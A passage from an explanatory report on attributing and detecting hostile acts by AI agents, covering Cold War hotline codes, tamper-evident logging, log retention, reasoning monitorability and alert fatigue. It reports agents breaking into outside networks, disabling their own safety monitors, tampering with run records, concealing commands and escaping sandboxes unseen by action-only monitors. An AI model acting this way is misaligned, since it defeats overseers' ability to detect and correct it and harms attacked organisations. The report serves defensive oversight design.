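The privacy objection has the least satisfactory answer. If every agent's acts can be traced to a person, whistleblowers and dissidents lose protection, and a leaked register would show criminals which agents to target. Chan and colleagues reply that an agent can be tied to an identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when the law requires, as internet providers do with customer records. That protects users, but it adds another delay before the victim learns whom to contact, and a foreign victim may wait longest.

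IDs seem worth having for commercial agents because most of their operators have something to gain from being identifiable. They will not settle disputes about military agents, whose owners want to keep them secret, so a government may have to ask its rival whose agent acted.

### How Washington and Moscow agreed to ask

The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for such questions in an agreement of 30 September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and interference with those systems, if either could lead to nuclear war.

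Exactly five years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol that made the messages faster. The National Security Archive first published the protocol in 2022. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* reproduces its six messages. Each consisted of the word ATOM and a number, which stood for a full text that both sides already held in English and Russian.

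| Message | Situation | What the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident, with a possible nuclear detonation | Promises details |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Asks for an urgent explanation |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with warning systems or their communications | Asks for an urgent explanation |
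| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has gone astray after a failed launch | Promises details |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident, in which the sender might misread the other side's actions | Asks for an urgent explanation |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident, in which the other side might misread the sender's actions | Promises details |

The codes let a government ask a question without making an accusation. It could send ATOM 222 to report an object on a screen without saying whose it was. The protocol also required the recipient to send any relevant information it had, so silence would have broken an agreement.

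The messages travelled over the hotline, a set of teletype circuits between Washington and Moscow. According to the Pentagon, Washington could send a message of two or three sentences within five minutes of the president's approval, and translating an incoming message took about ten minutes. The codes removed the need to translate the first message. Like the missile-warning conferences, such an exchange would be too slow to stop an AI agent, but it could still prevent a retaliation.

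Former presidents disclosed little about their use of the hotline to Moscow outside the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* that June, President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft leaving a US carrier were going to the ship's aid. The message explained a movement that Soviet officers could see and might have misread.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

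In September 2026 the United States and China announced a similar channel for AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council one for "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese text did not use it. Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

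The announcements that created the channel do not define an incident, name the offices at either end or require anyone to reply. The 1976 protocol specified which situations it covered and required a response, and it had two equally valid texts. Without a definition, an American officer who found an unknown agent in a military network would not know whether it counted as an incident.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that the US and Chinese governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. An incident in February 2023 supports their argument. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. The channel would also need to be separate from the networks that an AI agent might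 attack, or the attack could cut off the governments' means of asking about it.

A list of AI messages could borrow from the ATOM codes. The sender could use one message to report that an unknown agent is active in its network and ask whether the other side recognises it. It could use others to warn that one of its own agents is out of control, or that it is about to disconnect its networks as a precaution. In the flash war between North and South, the disconnection message would have given South's officers an innocent explanation for North's closed links.

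### Should anyone believe a denial?

A bare denial carries almost no information, because innocent and guilty governments both issue them. Suppose the port's government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival ordered the attack. If an innocent rival would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95 per cent of the time, a denial lowers that estimate only to about 49 per cent.

An admission can be more persuasive than a denial. Suppose the rival says the agent was its own but nobody ordered the attack. If a government whose agent acted without orders would say this in 6 cases out of 10, and one that had ordered the attack in only 1 out of 10, the chance that the rival ordered it falls to 14 per cent. The statement is convincing because it harms the rival, which accepts liability and reveals that it has such an agent. But if the excuse works, guilty governments will learn to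 use it. Once they offer it in 5 cases out of 10, the chance falls only to 45 per cent.

On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile without a warhead crossed the border and crashed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India said nothing in public until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan asked why India had not told it at once and demanded a joint investigation. It did not get one, but it did not retaliate. India later dismissed three air force officers.

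India's account was plausible partly because a single unarmed missile that hit nothing of value made little sense as an attack. An agent's intrusion may seem more deliberate. The attack on Hugging Face looked planned, and a foreign government would have found it hard to believe that nobody had ordered it.

Stopping the agent is a sensible first response, but it does not prove innocence. Rid and Buchanan report that the operators of Careto, a spying operation, dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. Suspicion can also make officials distrust a rival's reasons for raising a concern. After the false missile alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to express concern, and some American officials suspected a hidden political motive. Marshall Shulman of the State Department thought their suspicion foolish, since Washington would have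 worried about a similar alert in the Soviet Union.

A government could support its denial by letting others check evidence such as the agent's instructions and the messages of the people in charge of it. A military would hesitate to show these to a rival, because they might reveal its methods and other targets, but it could show them to inspectors from a third country. The inspectors would still need a reason to believe the evidence was complete and unaltered, and a government would struggle to provide that reason if it began collecting the evidence only after the accusation.

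## What must an AI system record for hostile acts to be seen?

Records kept from the start could support a government's denial, and could also show its own overseers that an agent has attacked someone, perhaps before the victim notices. Observability, meaning how well outsiders can tell what a system is doing from its outputs and records, therefore depends largely on what the operator decides before the agent starts work.

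Keeping records does not by itself speed up detection. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its models' break-ins but didn't discover the break-ins until months later, because nobody had looked at the transcripts. A log must be simple enough for a program to check while the agent is working. It must also contain everything an investigator would need a year later.

### Six things to record

For each kind of log entry, the table shows what a good log could have contained when the contractor's agent broke into the port's network at 02:00, and a real failure that such an entry might have shortened. The agent had started at 18:00 and acted every five seconds, so the 02:00 login was about its 5,760th action.

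| What to record | Entry for the port | Failure it might have shortened |
|---|---|---|
| The action and its target | Logs in to the port's internal schedule server as a clerk | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Time and order | 02:00:00 UTC, action 5,760, after the refusal at action 5,640 | Investigators of the 2010 flash crash had to reconcile records from many exchanges |
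| Model, instance and operator | Model version, instance 4471, the contractor | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until a week after cutting them off |
| Instruction and permitted scope | Collect schedules by morning, from the public server only | OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a hacking test on 27 June and let the test run on |
| Effect outside the system | The contractor's network gateway records a connection to the port's internal server | METR found transcripts in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another |
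| Signal that recording works | Sent every ten seconds | OpenAI's agents switched off a system that was monitoring them |

Other groups have drawn up similar lists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, and the plans it rejected. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping their logs consistent.

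An AI agent's audit record can easily leave out the target of an action. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum fields for such a record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that these include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. An entry that reads "sent an email" could therefore describe a routine report or a leak.

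Intrusions have gone unnoticed before because logs lacked this kind of detail. In June 2023 the US State Department used a log of which messages each account had opened to discover that hackers were reading its email. Microsoft charged extra for that log, so customers without it could not have made the same discovery. After the intrusion, Microsoft gave more customers the log at no extra cost.

A clock accurate to within a second is good enough for an agent that acts every five seconds, but not for two network defences that respond to each other within thousandths of a second. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way to order such events without accurate clocks. Each machine numbers its messages, and a machine that receives one gives its next action a higher number. If the machines in the flash war between North and South had done this, investigators could have compared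 the two logs and seen that South's probe came after North's.

A monitoring program can check each action against a stated scope. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed, and to give the same statement to the monitor. It also wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a false claim may lead a model to doubt that the systems it finds are real. If the scope of OpenAI's test had excluded every machine but the practice target, the port scan on 27 June would have been an obvious violation.

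Something other than the agent has to record the effects of the agent's actions. Zhao illustrates this with an invented company that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in a chat window. The mail gateway's log shows that the email went out with an attachment. The server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for it, so the company's claim is false. The agent's log alone would have made the email look properly approved.

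### A signal that recording still works

An empty log can mean that the agent did nothing or that the recorder has stopped. *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company's agents switched off the system monitoring them for misbehaviour. If the recorder sent a regular signal, the loss of that signal would reveal such a shutdown within seconds. The signal has to come from a program outside the agent's control, or the agent could keep it going after stopping the recording.

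The signal must not resemble an alarm. NORAD's constant test message was formatted as an attack warning with zeros for the number of missiles, and in June 1980 a faulty chip turned it into a false warning. A safer signal would give only the recorder's number and a count of its entries so far. If the count is 5,760 and the store holds 5,700 entries, 60 are missing.

Ordinary network faults would also interrupt the signal, so the recorder should keep unsent entries and send them when the connection returns. Late entries suggest a network fault, while entries that never arrive suggest that somebody or something disabled the recorder.

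### Making the log hard to alter

An agent that controls a machine can change any file on it, including its own log. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs. METR found no evidence that any had altered the recorded reasoning.

The simplest protection is to keep the log on a separate machine that accepts new entries from the agent's computer but no commands to read, change or delete old ones. The recorder should be placed between the agent and its tools, so that it copies each command before the command runs.

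People who run the separate machine could still alter the log, but a hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in a chain each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's. The table uses a toy rule that adds the previous fingerprint to the number of files the agent copied, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Files copied | Calculation | Fingerprint |
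|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (0 + 3) × 37 = 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 40 | (111 + 40) × 37 = 5,587 | 587 |
| 3 | 5 | (587 + 5) × 37 = 21,904 | 904 |

Suppose somebody changes the file count in entry 2 from 40 to 4. The entry's fingerprint should then be 255, so the recorded 587 reveals the change. A more careful forger would also recalculate the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3, and the chain would end in 620 with no visible fault. But if an outside auditor had received the original final fingerprint, 904, that night, the auditor would know that the log had changed.

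The toy rule is easy to cheat, because 1,040 files would give the same fingerprint as 40. Designers of real hash functions make it impractical to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

The second party is therefore essential. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an operator that keeps a tamper-evident log entirely within its own systems still has to be trusted. The second party could be an auditor, a time-stamping service or a public ledger, and it needs only the log's fingerprints.

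These methods are old and require few resources. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to time-stamp documents, and to Schneier and Kelsey, who protected the entries a machine had written before an intruder took it over. Later systems combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. An auditor can then check a single entry without reading the others. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

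Websites already depend on such a log. After the break-in at DigiNotar, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of websites' certificates. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. A public log of fingerprints of agents' actions would be less useful to a victim, who could not read the actions from the fingerprints, but it would stop an operator from rewriting its records after a complaint.

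A hash chain cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. Auditors distinguish integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (the log contains everything that happened). Zhao offers a proof that, under stated assumptions, nobody can confirm a claim about all of an agent's actions without an independent record in which every such action must appear. For the contractor's agent, that record could be as simple as the network gateway's list of connections. One connection to the port with no matching entry in the agent's log would be enough to start an inquiry.

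### The comparison with flight recorders

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data, such as height, speed and the position of the controls, and another for sounds in the cockpit. Both can survive a crash and a fire. Several groups have proposed an equivalent for AI agents, and experience in aviation supports most of the specification above.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 supports keeping a second copy of an AI system's records elsewhere. After the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, its recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years. But it had sent automatic maintenance messages by satellite in its last minutes, and investigators learned from them within days that its speed readings had been inconsistent.

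The crash of SilkAir Flight 185 in Indonesia in 1997 supports putting a recorder out of reach of those it records. Both of the plane's recorders stopped before it crashed. American investigators suspected that a pilot had disconnected them, but the Indonesian authorities could not establish the cause of the crash.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that chains an agent's log entries and places their fingerprints on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy. The system encrypts the entries, and the operator can disclose them one at a time. It is meant to add less than a thousandth of a second to each event and requires no change to the agent's logic. It does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, so an operator would still need a separate record of what left its network.

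The flight recorder analogy doesn't hold for detection, because investigators look for a recorder when they already know that an aircraft has crashed. When one of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in January 2026, nothing visible had gone wrong, so nobody searched the company's records. A closer comparison is with the many airlines that routinely download data from ordinary flights and search it for near misses.

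### How long to keep the records

A log helps only if it still exists when somebody discovers the attack. The table compares two common storage periods, 90 days and six months (counted as 183 days), with how long some intrusions went unnoticed.

| Case | Time until discovery | Lost with 90 days | Lost with six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest break-in from Anthropic's July review | 84 to 112 days | Possibly everything | Nothing |
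| Median espionage intrusion in 2025 | 122 days | First 32 days | Nothing |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | Six to eight months | Everything | Probably everything |
| BRICKSTORM, on average | 393 days | First 303 days | First 210 days |
| SolarWinds | About 15 months | First year | First nine months |

The logs from the first days of an intrusion are the worst to lose, because they show how the intruder got in. Half of espionage intrusions last longer than 122 days, so a victim that keeps logs for only 90 days would have no record of the break-in in more than half of them. Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate short incidents, because an AI agent that finishes within a day leaves no record once that day's logs expire, while a spy who stays for a year still appears in the most recent 90 days.

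Microsoft learned this during the State Department case. The hackers had used a stolen signing key, which let them pose as almost any user. Microsoft suspected they had taken the key from its network about two years earlier, but could not confirm this because it had not kept its logs long enough.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period if an incident needs investigation. The extension would not help with an unnoticed attack, because nobody would know to request it. The paper also suggests storing logs for longer wherever incidents would be more likely or more severe, even if none has been detected. This is the better rule for an agent that can reach other organisations' networks.

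In 2021, after SolarWinds, the White House told federal agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in ready access and another 18 months in storage. That total of 30 months would cover every case in the table, but not Volt Typhoon's five years. Kutscher also advises companies to send logs from network devices to central storage, because the devices have little storage space.

### The model's visible reasoning

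An action log shows what an agent did but often not why. The model's written reasoning can show the reason. At the port, the action log would show a login with a clerk's password. The reasoning might show that the agent tried the password to finish on time after the public server refused it access. That would be good evidence that nobody had ordered the break-in.

Recording a model's reasoning also helps with detection. In tests described in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), for which the UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts, calls reasoning the most informative signal available to monitors. A log of actions is the minimum, and it works best when the harmful act is plainly incriminating.

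Messages between agents should be treated the same way. *"Be transparent only if asked"* (Garfinkle, 2026) described the revealing notes that OpenAI's rogue agents had left. But investigators cannot trust everything an agent writes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people online. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

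In December 2026 the institute reported that models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested managed only 6-minute problems.

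Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The researchers gave explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

It is not safe to rely only on monitoring an AI system's actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The tested version, which had its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to disguise.

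If an agent writes that it is about to break into a network nobody allowed it to enter, overseers should therefore treat that as strong evidence of a hostile act and raise an alarm immediately. Innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that an agent is behaving well, and it gets weaker as models improve.

Developers can slow the decline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls readable reasoning fragile in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It advises companies to publish tests of how well monitors can read their models, and to avoid training the reasoning to "look nice". Anthropic tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning because that could teach them to hide it. In spring 2026, it found that some training runs had done this by accident, and it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

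### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules on logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that make these systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum would cover the median espionage intrusion but probably not Anthropic's January incident. As Zhao notes, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

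These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These uses include law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles on logs.

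Even then, the Act will not cover many of the systems that could start an unsanctioned conflict. Article 2 exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but lawyers could dispute whether that includes a test that reached the internet by mistake. The contractor's agent would probably fall outside the logging rules, because collecting shipping schedules is not a high-risk use.

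American military policy is less specific. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The department's 2020 AI principles add that systems should be traceable, with methods, data sources and documentation that its staff can audit. Neither document specifies which log entries to keep or for how long. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, where unsanctioned attacks have already happened.

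### What companies record now

Outsiders know little about what deployed agents log. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found none for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields. Most of the agents did not by default disclose to users or third parties that they were AI. The researchers invited the companies to correct their entries, and four sent substantive comments. A company may keep logs it has not disclosed, but a victim would not know what to ask for.

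*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74 per cent of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21 per cent had mature arrangements for governing them. Managers were judging their own companies, so the 21 per cent figure may be too high. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that scans of existing agent software found it does not provide everything an audit needs. It also found that investigators can sometimes recover part of what happened when ordinary logs are missing.

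Some attacks were discovered only because outsiders looked. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) wrote in *Suspicious Minds* in November that independent researchers had recently found a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software service. If logs from May had been kept for only 90 days, they would have expired by the end of August.

### What it would cost

Storage is the smallest expense. An agent that acts every five seconds makes 17,280 entries a day. If a short entry takes one kilobyte, 400 days of entries fill about 7 gigabytes. Including the agent's full reasoning and everything it read might bring each entry to 50 kilobytes, or 346 gigabytes over the same period. At an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte a month, a company with a thousand agents would pay about $3,500 a month to store the full entries. It could delete the long text after a year and keep the short entries for five years.

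Checking the entries costs more because people cannot read millions of transcripts and must pay for programs or models that can. Planners can also badly underestimate the volume of records, as they did with the stock market's audit trail.

The log itself would attract spies because it would list passwords, internal addresses and unrepaired weaknesses. In 2024 American officials revealed that hackers they linked to China had broken into telephone companies and taken records of customers' calls. A recorder can reduce the danger by storing a fingerprint of each password, made with a secret key, instead of the password. Investigators could still find a match between two logs, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with stolen credentials, if both sides used the same key.

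Logs also contain personal data, because agents read people's email and documents. Encrypting the logs and disclosing only single entries would limit the exposure, but a monitor that checks every action has to see the contents. Short entries are again a reasonable compromise, because a record that an agent logged in to a port's server contains little information about any customer.

Rival states would be the least willing to share logs, since a military agent's targets reveal what its government wants to know. Instead, each state could give a third country's inspectors a fingerprint of that day's log every midnight. The fingerprint would disclose nothing about the log's contents if the state mixed in a random number to prevent guessing. If an agent then attacked a port and a state was accused, that state could show the inspectors its entries for that night, and they could confirm that nobody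 had written or changed them after the accusation.

The exchange would not prove that the state had recorded all its agents. A government that planned an attack could run it on unrecorded machines and hand over a perfect log of everything else. The fingerprints would most help a government that had not ordered the attack but had recorded the agent responsible.

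## Can people act in time once an alarm sounds?

A log that exposes a hostile act is of little use until someone with the power to stop the agent reads the alarm and believes it. At the port, a monitoring program flagged the odd login after 40 minutes, but the alert took another 6 hours 35 minutes to reach the security chief. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 4,740 actions during that second delay.

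### Alerts that nobody opens

Security teams never investigate many of the alerts they receive. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) describes a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 649 security and IT staff whose organisations received more than 4,000 alerts a day on average and investigated only 37 per cent of them. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) reports that Vectra AI, a security company, found the same rate among 1,450 people with an average of 2,992 alerts a day. In a survey of 250 people by another vendor, Prophet Security, respondents left 28 per cent of alerts uninvestigated, compared with 63 per cent in the other two surveys, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). The median organisation in Prophet's survey received only about 100 alerts a day, which probably explains much of the difference.

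Companies that sell tools for this work paid for all three surveys, so they had a motive to make the problem look large. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) mentions this about the Ponemon study but adds that the results match what security staff have said for years. The results are also believable because 4,000 alerts, at ten minutes each, would keep 83 people busy for an eight-hour shift.

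Ignoring an alert is usually harmless. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes a study of 25 million alerts, which estimated that a typical organisation with 450,000 alerts a year fails to investigate about 54 real threats, or one missed threat for every 8,300 alerts. (The article also calls the 54 "one percent" of the alerts, but one percent of 450,000 is 4,500, so the percentage probably refers to a smaller group.) But 60 per cent of Prophet's respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident.

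### Why watchers miss things

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular jumps and report an occasional double jump. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of the two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

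Telling the watchers to concentrate did not help. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes had a similar effect.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become worse at telling a target from the background, they may become more reluctant to report one, or their minds may wander. Reluctance would be a particular problem when attacks are rare. In an experiment from the 1960s, targets made up between 2 and 36 per cent of what people saw, and people caught a larger share of the targets when there were more of them. Real attacks make up far less than 2 per cent of security alerts.

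Mackworth's clock test resembles a quiet night at a missile-warning post more than the work of a security team with thousands of alerts. But staff in both jobs go long periods with almost no real attacks, and feedback could help them. A manager could plant fake attacks and tell staff afterwards whether they had caught them. In 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens, so somebody would have to be able to identify a fake within seconds.

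Staff who do look at an alert may accept the software's conclusion without question, which psychologists call automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition that covers two kinds of error: people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. Three airmen died in 2003 because of the second kind of error.

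### The Patriot shoot-downs

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot crews worked much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

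At 02:48 on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

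The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover types from all over the world, instead of those Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about.
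- The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes that could have recognised the aircraft.
- The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.
- Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

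If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Investigators took 12 months to examine the crew's one-minute decision, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*.

Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before the system fired. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired a missile, which searched for a target, hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

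Hawley (2007) notes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft in that war, so 82 per cent of the engagements were against real threats. Few detectors of computer intrusions are that accurate, but shooting at a friendly aircraft is much worse than wasting ten minutes on a false intrusion alarm. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed part of the problem on the base rate. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions while the Patriots faced nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. The crews were also using a largely automatic procedure better suited to a heavy missile attack.

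The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, doubts that this is enough. An American general described the crews' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, and a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules. The Tornado case supports his view, because the Patriot crew already had the power not to fire but needed more information and more time.

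### Authority without information

The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to fire but could not see what other units saw. After the second shoot-down, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That gave the decision to people with more information, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out whether the new rule would have led to deaths.

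A similar split can occur in a company. A night analyst may notice an odd login but need permission to disconnect a server that customers depend on. The executive who can give it may be asleep and may never have seen the server's normal traffic. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff on call understood much of what the agents were doing and still advised that the test could continue.

The owner can decide in advance which steps the analyst may take alone. Suppose that disconnecting the port's schedule server for ten minutes costs $5,000, and that doing so during a real attack saves $1 million. Disconnecting it is worthwhile on average if:

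chance that the alarm is true > cost of a false stop ÷ (cost of a false stop + saving from a true one)

Here the threshold is 5,000 ÷ 1,005,000, or about 0.5 per cent, so an alarm would justify a disconnection even if only 1 per cent of the detector's alarms were true. Firing a missile requires much stronger evidence, because nobody can undo it. In 1980, American bomber crews could start their engines on a doubtful warning because they could shut them down again, just as the analyst could reconnect the server.

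European law addresses the problem of authority in general terms. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on AI in medicine, explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let people override or interrupt them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed both requirements until at least December 2027.

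### Deadlines for telling the government

Other laws require companies to report serious incidents to an authority. The table lists each deadline and the number of actions an agent would take in that time at one action every five seconds.

| Law | Incident | Deadline | Agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 17,280 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 34,560 |
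| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | 51,840 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death of a person | 10 days | 172,800 |
| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 259,200 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | 259,200 |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the same postponement may delay it too.

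The deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long it can take to detect one. OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a week after the last known action in the attack. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. If Anthropic had discovered its January break-in as late as August, it could still have reported it on time.

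Some attacks may fall outside California's definition, which includes a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, injured nobody.

Public reports can still shorten the next delay by prompting other companies to check their own records. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to a state office two weeks later, Anthropic might have started much later or not at all. California exempts these reports from its public records law. A short public warning within a day would help other companies more than a complete account on day 15.

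### How American exchanges pause trading

An automatic pause can take effect before anyone reads an alarm. During the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause helped stop the fall. An advisory committee later recommended price limits for individual shares. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

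The resulting rule is called limit up-limit down. The LULD Operating Committee, which runs it, explains that computers calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes and set a band around it. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, so a share with an average price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins, which gives brief disturbances time to pass. Trading continues if buyers take the offers at that price or the sellers cancel them in time. If not, the exchange that lists the share halts trading in it for at least five minutes, which gives people time to look.

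On Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy losses in Asian markets, the rule triggered 1,278 trading halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of them were in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of investments and whose shares trade on an exchange. Four-fifths of these products had no halts, but trading in one fund was halted 11 times.

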